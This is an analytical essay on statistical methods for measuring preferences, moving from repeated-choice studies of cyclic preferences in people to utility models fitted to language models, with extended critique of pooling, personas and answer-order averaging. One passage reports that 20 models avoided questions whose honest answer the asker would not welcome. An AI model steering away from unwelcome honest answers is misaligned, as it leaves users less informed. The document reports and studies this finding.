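A group-level estimate of how common cyclic preferences are doesn't show whether everyone has them occasionally or a few people have them most of the time. In a reanalysis of an experiment in which 100 people answered each question twice, Birnbaum had estimated that 29% of true preference patterns were cycles. To distinguish between these possibilities, Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asked 24 students each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two students whose repeated answers matched only about half the time, as would be expected if they had pressed buttons at random.

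The questions came from four sets of three gambles. In one set, a student would draw a red, white or blue marble and win the following amount:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two of the three colors, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always picks the gamble that pays more on most colors will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

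In the group analysis, cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns, but hardly any student resembled this average. For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was a ranking. Seven had statistically significant cycles, which made up between 8% and 95% of their estimated patterns in the analysis that combined the four sets. Only one student's answers were consistent with the most-colors rule in all four sets.

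One student, S20, mostly gave other patterns for the first 21 sessions, then switched to the cycle and gave it without exception in the last eight. Yet S20's overall choice frequencies satisfied the triangle inequalities for all four sets of gambles, as did those of two other students with significant cycles. The triangle inequalities can therefore miss cycles in real data, as Birnbaum had shown they could with invented numbers.

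Students' answers often changed gradually. Students reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions. For 15 of the 22 students, answers differed significantly more between sessions that were further apart. This is strong evidence that people do not draw a new ranking independently before each question. The true-and-error model did better, though three students' answers departed from it significantly.

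Consistent answers did not always make sense. Birnbaum included two check questions in which one gamble was never worse than the other and sometimes better. One offered a choice between a gamble that paid $12, $12 or $8 and one that paid $10, $10 or $7. Five students picked the worse gamble more than half the time, and two of them did so every time, although they gave consistent answers to 99% of the main questions. All five regularly chose whichever gamble had the smaller spread of prizes. Birnbaum suggests that the experiment may have led them to use this rule, because almost every question paired a safer gamble with a riskier one. High self-agreement is good evidence that a person has a stable way of answering, but they may not answer that way outside the experiment.

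The study was small, and the mix of preferences varied greatly between samples. For the gambles in the table, an estimated 51% of patterns in the earlier experiment were the cycle opposite to the one the most-colors rule produces, compared with only 2% in this one. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, later tested 220 people with fewer repetitions, asking each question four times. This was enough to estimate two error rates per question instead of one.

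### Predicting a person's next answer

A researcher with repeated answers from each person can also fit several models to some of the answers and check which model best predicts the rest. The simplest model assumes that everyone has the same preferences. At the other extreme, the researcher can fit a separate model to each person. A mixture model assumes that people fall into a few types. A hierarchical model lets everyone differ but assumes that their preferences come from a common distribution, whose center and spread it estimates from the whole group. It then estimates each person's preferences using both their own answers and everyone else's.

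For a single question, a common hierarchical model assumes that people's probabilities of picking A follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If someone has picked A in k of n answers, the estimate of that person's probability is

(k + cm) / (n + c)

where m is the group average. The number c is large when people are alike, so that a few answers barely move the estimate away from m. For the pair of gambles that the 327 people judged twice, m is 0.66 and c is about 0.94. The table compares four predictions of the chance that a person will pick the safer gamble a third time.

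| The person's first two answers | One shared chooser | Own answers only | Hierarchical model | Two types with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer both times | 66% | 100% | 89% | 87% |
| One of each | 66% | 50% | 55% | 66% |
| Riskier both times | 66% | 0% | 21% | 16% |

The last column comes from the true-and-error model, which here amounts to a mixture of people who prefer the safer gamble and people who prefer the riskier one. It fits the pairs of answers exactly as well as the hierarchical model does, but the two models differ in how they explain switching. In the true-and-error model, a switch means that the person made one error and is no evidence of which gamble they prefer, while in the hierarchical model it suggests that they have no strong preference. A third answer from each person would show which model predicts better.

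The same approach works for utilities. In a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model, person i's utility for option x is

u_i(x) = u(x) + d_i(x)

where u(x) is the group's average utility and d_i(x) is a personal deviation, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Someone with only a few answers gets utilities close to the group's, while someone with hundreds of answers gets utilities that depend mostly on their own. Schramm (2020), in *Individual true and error model*, explores hierarchical fitting for the true-and-error model, as a way to study individuals with limited data.

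A model with more types always fits its training data at least as well as one with fewer, so comparisons between models must account for flexibility. One way is to test how well each model predicts held-out answers. Another is to use the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. Farrell and Lewandowsky cite evidence that this criterion works well for choosing the number of types. They also recommend testing whether people differ before choosing a model. They advise against fitting pooled data if the test finds differences, but pooling may be acceptable if it finds none. However, a small study can easily miss real differences.

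### When pooling is the better choice

All of these tests need several answers from each person, and fitting a separate model to each person takes many. If someone chooses between A and B twice and picks A both times, the Bradley-Terry model that best fits those two answers has an infinite utility difference between A and B. With ten options and one answer per pair, a single careless answer can change which option comes first.

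The self-agreement figures give a rough idea of when a person's own answers become more useful than the group's. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the probability p that a particular person will pick A. The person's own choice frequency over n answers has an average squared error of E[p(1 − p)]/n, where E is the average over people. The pooled frequency has an average squared error of Var(p). A person's own answers are therefore the better guide once

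n > self-disagreement / (self-agreement − agreement between people)

For the 327 people, this is 22% divided by 23%, or slightly less than one, so a single answer from a person is about as good a guide as the group's frequency. If the pooled frequency is 60% and the standard deviation of p is 5 percentage points, a person would have to answer the same question roughly 95 times for their own answers to be as good a guide.

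Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin made the case for pooling people's data in 2008, using simulations in which they knew the true values. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) summarizes that study and several others. Pooled analyses typically give valid results when people differ only a little and the model is simple. In those cases, pooling can be better than fitting each person separately, which often gives unreliable and biased estimates when each person supplies few answers. When people differ more, pooling can seriously bias some estimates.

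Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits*, are less favorable to pooling. They compared group and individual fits on memory and categorization experiments and on artificial data. The results depended strongly on the complexity of the model and the number of subjects. Only individual fits estimated the true parameter values reasonably accurately, and for a complex model they did so for only some of the parameters. Hierarchical models partly avoid this dilemma because they use the group's data without assuming that everyone is the same.

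Some models, if true of every individual, are also true of their average. Under a rule that the psychologist William Estes gave in 1956, each parameter in such a model must stand alone or multiply something that does not vary between people. For example, the time people take to find an item in short-term memory rises in a straight line with the number of items they are holding there. If each person has their own intercept and slope, the average times also form a straight line, with the average intercept and slope.

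Erdfelder and colleagues extend this idea to models of categorical answers. Suppose people recognize a word they have seen before with probability D, and otherwise guess that they have seen it with probability g, so they say yes with probability D + (1 − D)g. The same formula with the average D and g gives the group's average only if D and g are uncorrelated across people. If half the group has D = 0.8 and g = 0.2 and the other half has the reverse, everyone says yes 84% of the time, but the formula with the averages gives 75%. Averaging can also fail when parameters are uncorrelated. In a model of memory for word pairs, the probability of recalling both words separately contains the square of a parameter, and the average of the square is larger than the square of the average whenever people differ in that parameter.

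The Bradley-Terry model does not meet Estes's condition, because its utilities are inside an exponential. Researchers who have only one answer from each person still have little choice but to pool the answers.

Even when a model satisfies the condition, the inference works only from individuals to the group. Suppose one person's score on a task rises with practice as x² and another's as 2x − x², where x runs from 0 to 1. Their average is x, a straight line, although one person's curve gets steeper with practice and the other's gets flatter.

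## What is pooled when a utility model is fitted to a language model

Repeated questioning is easier with language models than with people, who may remember an earlier answer and will rarely answer the same question 60 times. A researcher can ask a model the same question any number of times, each time in a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier ones. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models in this way and concluded that large language models have coherent value systems. This is a claim about individuals, so to judge it we need to know what the researchers averaged and what counts as an individual.

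### From single letters to utilities

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the gift of a kayak, a fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact. In each prompt, they show the model two of these as options A and B and ask it to reply with a single letter indicating which implied state of the world it would prefer.

In most experiments, the researchers gave the model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. If the odds of answering A are o to 1 at temperature 1, they are o^(1/T) to 1 at temperature T. For example, a model that answers A 60% of the time at temperature 1 does so 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always when the temperature is close to zero. Researchers can therefore turn within-chooser noise up or down, which they cannot do with people. The fitted means hardly changed with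 temperature (the correlations were above 0.99) but were more sensitive to the number of samples. Ten samples are few enough that, if the true frequency is 60%, the wrong option wins a majority about one time in six.

They also asked each question with the options in both positions and combined the counts (order averaging). If a model gives the label "A" in both orders, it has chosen each option half the time, which they interpret as indifference.

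Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so an algorithm chose which ones to ask about. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a Thurstonian model to the answers. It then adds pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, refits the model, and repeats. Most of the questions therefore compare outcomes with similar fitted means. The sample of pairs is also uneven, so the fitted order need not match the Borda order.

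The last step is to test the fitted model on held-out pairs, counting only whether it predicts the majority's choice. Accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the language models. Larger language models also gave more lopsided answers and had fewer preference cycles. For the largest, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%.

The procedure treats different sources of variation differently:

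| Source of variation | What Mazeika and colleagues do with it |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one prompt | Average them into one frequency |
| The two answer orders | Average them into the same frequency |
| Wordings, languages and option labels | Fit utilities to each separately, then correlate them |
| Personas (the characters a model can speak as) | Use the default, except in a separate test |
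| Models | Fit each separately, but average some exchange rates between goods over models |

Averaging over ten answers to an identical prompt hides no variation between choosers. The answers all come from the same input and the same weights, the numbers that training sets, so each has the same probability of being A. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can skip the sampling. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with a similar set-up of 500 items and 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons. Its error estimates come from resampling the items and do not cover order effects or differences between training runs.

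A context is everything in the input apart from the two options, so the two answer orders are different contexts. A model can choose an outcome with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and the average of one half is then not its probability in either order.

Averaging over models has the same risks as averaging over people. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The researchers also pooled some scores over all the models. Questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome scored −310 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. All 20 models avoided such questions, so the pooled score has the right direction for each of them.

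The paper also describes the models' preferences over occupational tasks as similar, with professional and technical work at the top and real estate at the bottom. This shared ranking is less safe to apply to a single model, because rank correlations between models were typically 0.5 to 0.6, and for several pairs were close to zero or slightly negative.

### Stable across wordings, different across characters

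Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions inside long records of software engineering work. The fitted utilities correlated highly in all these tests. In one test, the utilities of seven outcomes barely changed over ten stages of a coding record. This is good evidence that the utilities do not depend on one particular wording.

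Beginning the prompt with a short sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" changed the utilities fitted to the answers far more than pages of code did. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and a simulated Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

Even a high correlation leaves room for many differences. If the utilities in two contexts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders is

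arccos(r) / π

| Correlation between two sets of utilities | Pairs in opposite orders | Number of pairs, for 500 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 5,600 |
| 0.98 | 6.4% | 8,000 |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 12,600 |
| 0.90 | 14.4% | 17,900 |
| 0.13 | 45.9% | 57,200 |

Some of these reversals would come from sampling error, and most would involve outcomes with similar utilities. But claims about values often concern such outcomes, for example saving the same number of people in two different countries. The correlation mostly reflects much larger gaps, such as the one between an asteroid impact and a kayak. Suppose that in both of two contexts, an asteroid impact has a utility of −3, a kayak 0 and a fall in poverty 2. Two other outcomes have utilities of 1.0 and 1.2 in the first context and 1.2 and 1.0 in the second. The correlation between the contexts is 0.997, even though the last two outcomes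 are ranked in opposite orders.

Averaging before correlating raises the figure further, much as Robinson found larger correlations between states than between people. Suppose an outcome's utility has a part that all contexts share, with variance c across outcomes, and a part specific to each context, with variance v. Two single contexts correlate at c/(c + v), but two averages over k contexts each correlate at

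c / (c + v/k)

If c and v are equal, single contexts correlate at 0.5, averages over two contexts at 0.67, and averages over ten at 0.91. A utility that combines both answer orders can therefore look more stable than the answers to any one prompt. A researcher making a claim about two particular outcomes should report the answers for that pair in every context.

### What is the individual?

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several things that could be the individual behind a language model's answers. The choice among them affects how much we claim when we say that "GPT-4o values x over y."

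One candidate is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. This is what developers train and release, and a safety assessment would ideally cover everything it does. Mazeika and colleagues also found that linear formulas could predict utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. A claim about the values of the model itself should hold across contexts, including different personas. The results from the simulated politicians contradict such a claim, at least for politically divisive outcomes. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers also objects that a model is an abstract object, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behavior varies too much to fit one coherent description.

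A defender of this view could reply that the weights might have values of their own that stay the same behind every role, just as an actor who plays a murderer does not want to kill anyone. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of such values in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked two open models to choose between tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear formula to predict these utilities from the models' internal activity. They then compared seven personas in one of the models, Gemma-3-27B.

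An evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant. But the formula trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243 when applied to activity recorded under that persona. By adding and subtracting the same internal pattern, the researchers could also change how often a given task was chosen from about 5% to 95%, on average, across six personas. The pattern therefore seems to track the preferences of whichever persona is active. The researchers found no clear sign of preferences that all the personas shared.

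A correlation of 0.243 is modest, and the experiment covered only a few prompted personas. Still, it weakens the argument that values found in internal activity belong to the weights, because the same internal pattern can represent an assistant's preferences in one conversation and a villain's in the next.

A second candidate is the default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when the prompt names no other character. A value claim then means that the model picks x over y whenever it speaks as this assistant. The stability across languages, wordings and coding records supports this reading. The reading also matches *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same.

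This definition can make the claim circular. If consistent values are what make something a persona, then finding consistent values within it proves little. Researchers need a separate way to tell which persona is active, and internal activity may provide one. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which three models played 275 roles. In each model, the main difference between roles was how close they were to the usual assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that emotional conversations could move a model away from the usual assistant. Coding records are therefore a fairly mild test of stability, and an argument or a plea for help might change the utilities more.

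A third candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. They argue from how much information a model carries forward within a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next piece of text after 100 earlier ones involves 64,000 separate links to them. Some of this information resembles an intention, as when Claude represents a rhyme word internally before writing the line that leads up to it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors a similar view, in which we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory.

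If each conversation is a separate chooser, a utility study resembles a survey in which thousands of people each answer one question. The resulting utilities describe this population, and a claim about a single chooser's values applies only to one conversation. Conversations that start from the same prompt are exact copies, so the choosers are unusually alike. But each conversation ends after a one-letter answer, so the study gives no evidence of how a preference lasts through a longer exchange.

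A single run of the model produces one answer, which cannot show a tendency to prefer anything. If we went further and counted every run as an individual, we could report only which answer the model gave on each occasion.

These experiments best support attributing the utilities to the default persona, since the tests kept that persona in place and found similar utilities across many contexts. Any claim about the weights would need evidence from other personas too.

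### One model, many characters

Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it is trained to predict text by a huge number of writers. In their account, post-training then turns this base model into a chatbot by selecting and refining one of those characters, the assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the model has any agency of its own, separate from the characters.

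A base model might answer like a mixture of writers because it is trained to predict text. Suppose a share p of texts continues with the word "coffee" and the rest with "tea", and the model gives "coffee" a probability of q. Like a Bradley-Terry fit, training in effect minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, so the ideal q equals p. If the prompt does not indicate who is writing, the best prediction is the pooled frequency among possible writers. A base model that had learned from the 105 people with fixed rankings would ideally pick A over B two thirds of the time, so across separate conversations it would look like a single noisy chooser.

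Within one conversation, the answers would also be evidence of who is speaking. After a choice of B over A, the best estimate of the probability of choosing B over C would rise from 2/3 to 6/7, as it did for a stranger from that population. A researcher could look for such a mixture by asking several related questions in the same conversation. However, a model may also stick to its earlier answers simply because most texts are consistent, so the result would need careful interpretation.

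Mazeika and colleagues deliberately trained a mixture of preferences into a model. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens, with profiles based on United States census data, and recorded their votes. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the vote shares in its own answers. Its agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Where the citizens split four to two, this training pushes the model toward giving the majority's answer two thirds of the time. The variation in its answers would then reflect disagreement among the simulated citizens, even though all the answers come from one set of weights.

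If post-training makes one character much more likely, a model's preferences can look more coherent even though no character has changed. Suppose a model answers 95% of the time as a character who ranks the options A, B, C, and otherwise as a random member of the 105, none of whom has cyclic preferences. It then picks A over B and B over C about 98% of the time each, and A over C 99% of the time. If it picks a new character before each answer, the chance of a cycle is just under 1%, compared with 18% when every answer comes from a random member of the 105.

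The low cycle rates in large models might therefore partly reflect a steadier choice of character. Mazeika and colleagues mainly compared chat models of different sizes, so another possible explanation is that the larger ones understood the questions better.

The account predicts that base models will have weaker preferences than chatbots when the prompt does not identify a speaker, and that base models' preferences will change greatly when it does. Chatbots should have strong default preferences, but prompts should still be able to bring out other characters. In line with this, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal patterns for several character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training. The same patterns could still steer the model's behavior after post-training.

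In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) compared a base model with a chatbot. They tested whether a model picks a better version of an outcome over a fixed alternative at least as often as it picks a worse version. With reasoning switched off, the chat version of GLM-4.5 kept seven versions in the right order in 79.5% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the base version. The base model did generally favor better versions, as one would expect from a mixture of characters who mostly agree. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. They scored the base model by exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure, but tested the chatbot at temperature 0, where ties are common and do not count as failures.

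The assistant itself could also be a mixture. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. Its views on money might then come from one group of writers and its views on animals from another. A single utility scale could still fit well if most comparisons were easy, so good accuracy over a wide range of outcomes would not show that the assistant's values are consistent with one another.

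### From good fit to coherent values

Later studies have adopted both the procedure and the inference from a good fit to coherent values. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, tested GPT-5.1 on 144 teaching scenarios. Each of 48 principles that a panel of experts had discussed had one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that violates it. The study collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs of scenarios. It reports that 99.78% of sampled triples were free of cycles and that a Thurstonian model predicted 92.79% of the majority choices. Autenrieth concludes that GPT-5.1 takes coherent positions even on questions that divide the experts, such as how AI should respond to students' emotions.

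High scores are easier to reach because the scenarios are of three kinds. Of the 10,296 pairs, 6,912 contain scenarios of different kinds, such as one that follows a principle and one that violates another. Suppose a language model always preferred following a principle to neutrality, and neutrality to violating one, but its majority choices within each kind were random. About 97% of triples would still be free of cycles, and a utility model would predict about 84% of the choices. GPT-5.1's results are better than this, so it probably also has some order of preference within each kind. But if the utility model predicted every comparison between kinds correctly, its accuracy within kinds was only about 78%. The contested questions depend on particular comparisons, and the overall scores give little information about those.

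*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a good fit more cautiously, as a check before a test of behavior. It fits a separate ranking for each combination of model and subject area, and all 28 rankings have a held-out accuracy above 85%. It then tests whether models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they rank highly. This is a stricter test of the utilities, because a ranking inferred from single-letter answers has to predict a different kind of behavior.

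Autenrieth also adopts the earlier interpretation of order effects, treating answers that change with the order as a sign of weak preference. Five of the ten answers for each pair came from one order and five from the other, so a pooled frequency of one half could also come from a model that always answers A, whatever the options are.

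## Whether averaging over answer order shows indifference or hides a position habit

Position lock means choosing the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. Averaging over answer order makes a locked model look the same as one that answers at random, and it can make a model with a real preference look almost as undecided.

| Model | Picks x when x comes first | Picks x when x comes second | Average |
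|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers x, but leans strongly toward A | 98% | 12% | 55% |

### The arithmetic of two orders

The bottom row comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one added term. Let d be the utility difference between x and y, and let b be the position effect, the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds. Then

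log-odds of choosing x = d + b, when x comes first

log-odds of choosing x = d − b, when x comes second

If d is 1 and b is 3, the log-odds of picking x are 4 in one order and −2 in the other, and the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.119. Their average is 0.551, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.20. Without a position effect, the model would pick x with probability 0.73.

As long as b is the same in both orders, the average still has the right direction: it is above one half whenever d is positive. But its size depends on b as well as d. If b were 1, the same utility difference would give averaged log-odds of 0.80. Two pairs with equal utility differences can therefore seem to differ fourfold only because position matters more for one of them.

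Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities solves this, since (4 − 2)/2 = 1. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this correction when they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. For the seven models with downloadable weights, they could read the exact log-odds from a single run.

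For the other models they mostly had to rely on samples, and log-odds are hard to estimate from a few answers. In the example, a model that answers ten times with x first has an 83% chance of picking x all ten times, which makes the observed log-odds infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each count, which gives log-odds of 3.04 instead of the true 4. With x second, the model picks x about once in ten answers. If it picks x zero, one or two times in that order, after picking it all ten times with x first, the average of the two corrected log-odds is 0, 0.60 or 0.91. To measure log-odds of 4 with a standard error of 0.5, a researcher would need about 226 answers with x first.

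A researcher with few samples can instead estimate one position effect across all questions, much like the home advantage in Yan's model. Buchanan and Foster did this for the models they sampled. But the position effect may differ between questions. For Qwen3-8B, their estimate was +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and averaged −0.99 over ten random sets. A single correction would then push some answers in the wrong direction.

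### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend order averaging in Appendix G of *Utility Engineering*. They argue that a model with no preference still has to reply with a letter, and may do so by always giving the same one. When GPT-4o had no firm choice between two outcomes, it often leaned toward "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". On this reading, averaging over both orders correctly counts always giving the same letter as a 50–50 preference.

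As evidence, they report that across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders had clearly better held-out accuracy than utilities fitted without averaging. They also asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster's results support part of this argument. They offered models two identical portfolios, so there was nothing to prefer. Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, gave one letter more than 95% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42. So indifference often produces a lock, but a lock could also have other causes.

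The car example is consistent with a model that has a preference at $3,000. Suppose that, without any effect of position, GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing the money over the car are −7 at $1,000, 1 at $3,000 and 7 at $10,000, and that being listed first adds 4 to an option's log-odds. In either order, it would then choose the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000 at least 95% of the time. At $3,000 it would answer "A" at least 95% of the time in either order, even though it prefers the money by odds of 2.7 to 1.

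### Whether better fit can decide the matter

The improvement in held-out accuracy does not distinguish between these explanations either. Suppose a model decides 70% of pairs by content, following one consistent utility scale, and always answers "A" on the other 30%. If a researcher asks about each pair in only one order, the winner in that 30% is whichever option happened to come first. A utility scale can predict those winners at best about half the time, so accuracy cannot get much above 85%.

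Averaging over both orders removes these arbitrary winners. If the model is indifferent on the locked pairs, they become ties. If it has weak preferences that position overrides, the average recovers their direction, given enough answers. The fit would improve in both cases, and it would improve even if the lock had nothing to do with preference and occurred, for example, whenever the question was long. Mazeika and colleagues' result is good evidence that two orders are better than one, but we can infer little from it about what a model prefers on the locked pairs.

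Exact log-odds are more informative. For each of the seven downloadable models, Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs of portfolios into three kinds, with 180 pairs of each kind. They counted a pair as decided by position if the model favored the same slot in both orders.

| Kind of pair | Decided by position | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
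| The portfolio with the higher return also has the higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The two portfolios have equal fitted utilities | 42% | 1.8 |

Position therefore matters most when the options are close in utility, as Mazeika and colleagues' account predicts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models that judge other models' answers, with position bias strongest when the answers are similar in quality.

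A model can still prefer one of two options whose fitted utilities are close. The right-hand column shows the size of the preference, whichever option it favors, after removing the position effect. Even for portfolios with equal fitted utilities, it averages 1.8, or odds of about 6 to 1. That average includes pairs that the models decided by content, so preferences on the locked pairs were probably weaker. In the model with d and b, a lock shows only that the utility difference is smaller than the position effect. If the position effect is 0.2, the model is nearly indifferent, but if it is 3, the model could prefer one option by odds of almost 20 to 1.

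Another approach is to offer the model a neutral answer. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but consistently rated the lives as equally valuable on a five-point scale that included one. This supports indifference, although the model may also have learned that "neutral" is the proper reply to such a question.

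Neutral answers can also mean different things. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer preference questions with "equal preference" or "depends", and they chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time. Some models mostly chose "depends", which suggests that the question lacked a detail they needed. A forced choice cannot distinguish a lack of detail from indifference.

Indifferent choosers also don't have to split their answers evenly. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer for a user whom the prompt described as having no preference about color or some other feature. When the researchers changed an unrelated trait, such as the user's attitude to risk, the models' choices shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of 477 test cases. The researchers measured each shift separately within each answer order.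 If they had averaged the orders first, a 20-point rise in one and a 20-point fall in the other would have canceled out.

### Locks that depend on the access route

Researchers also use order-averaged answers to measure how committed a model is to its values. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, such as fairness against the greater total benefit. They collected 40 answers per dilemma, 20 in each order. If P is the share of all 40 answers that favor one side, their concentration index is the average over dilemmas of

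2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 if a model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it takes both sides equally often. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders. Because "B" stood for a different side in each order, the model took each side exactly half the time, and the dilemma added nothing to the index.

Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the most common answer letter was the same in both orders. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated with the index at −0.986. They call this correlation largely structural, not a discovery, because locked dilemmas lower the index by construction. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, which limits its index to about 0.39. It scored 0.34 overall but 0.62 on the other seven dilemmas, so it was far from neutral on those.

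The more important evidence comes from Won and colleagues, who asked the same questions in three ways. They first used ordinary client programs, then queried the models directly, and finally let them reason before answering.

| | Client program | Direct access | Direct access with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
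| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, locked share | 1.00 | no usable answers | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, concentration index | 0.06 | no usable answers | 0.63 |

Through the client program, DeepSeek-V4-Flash seemed almost completely indifferent on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning, it took clear sides on many of them, though Won and colleagues do not claim that these answers show its true values. Someone who favors the indifference reading could reply that the model had no preferences until it reasoned. If so, the indifference is specific to one context, and a researcher cannot attribute it to the model in general.

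Some of these locks could be due to chance, because a model that answers at random will sometimes favor the same letter in both orders. With 20 answers per order, each letter has a 0.412 probability of winning a majority, and the remaining cases are ties. The probability that the same letter wins in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, which gives about six locks in 18 dilemmas. Chance does not easily explain Opus 4.8's 11 locks (p ≈ 0.017), but it could explain the nine from a related model, Claude Sonnet 5 (p ≈ 0.12). It could also explain Opus 4.8's seven locks with direct access and four with reasoning.

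The role of reasoning is uncertain too. The largest change in Opus 4.8's index came from switching to direct access, with reasoning off both times. Even at the highest reasoning setting, the model reasoned before only 18% of its answers. The drop from 0.39 to 0.22 amounts to three dilemmas. The researchers wrote the dilemmas themselves and asked them in Korean. With direct access and English translations, Opus 4.8's index rose from 0.66 to 0.82. A later model, Claude Opus 5, was locked on three dilemmas in Korean and at most one in English.

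Other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to factual multiple-choice questions greatly reduced position bias in almost every model. Buchanan and Foster found the opposite in the four models they tested with step-by-step reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the position effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63. All four models also became more sensitive to the portfolios themselves, but by a smaller factor. Factual questions have a correct answer that reasoning can help a model reach. When a model chooses between portfolios, its written reasoning may just justify the option it already favored.

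### Comparisons that cancel the effect

A position habit may do little harm if researchers only compare averages that it distorts equally. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models favored model-written text much more than human judges did. Žatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data to see whether a model is especially likely to choose its own text. The estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

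Suppose position decides a share s of the items, and the model-written text wins a share c of the rest. Averaged over both orders, the model-written text then wins

(1 − s)c + s/2

so a larger s moves the result closer to one half. In the 27 runs with position records, s had a median of 0.40 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.84. Each run covered one model's choices about one writer's text. Leaving out the items that position decided changed the winning share by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.42.

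Excluding the items that position decided hardly changed the main contrast. In the four cases where Žatuchin could check it, models chose their own text 2.6 points less often than other models chose the same text with all items included, and 2.5 points less often with those items excluded.

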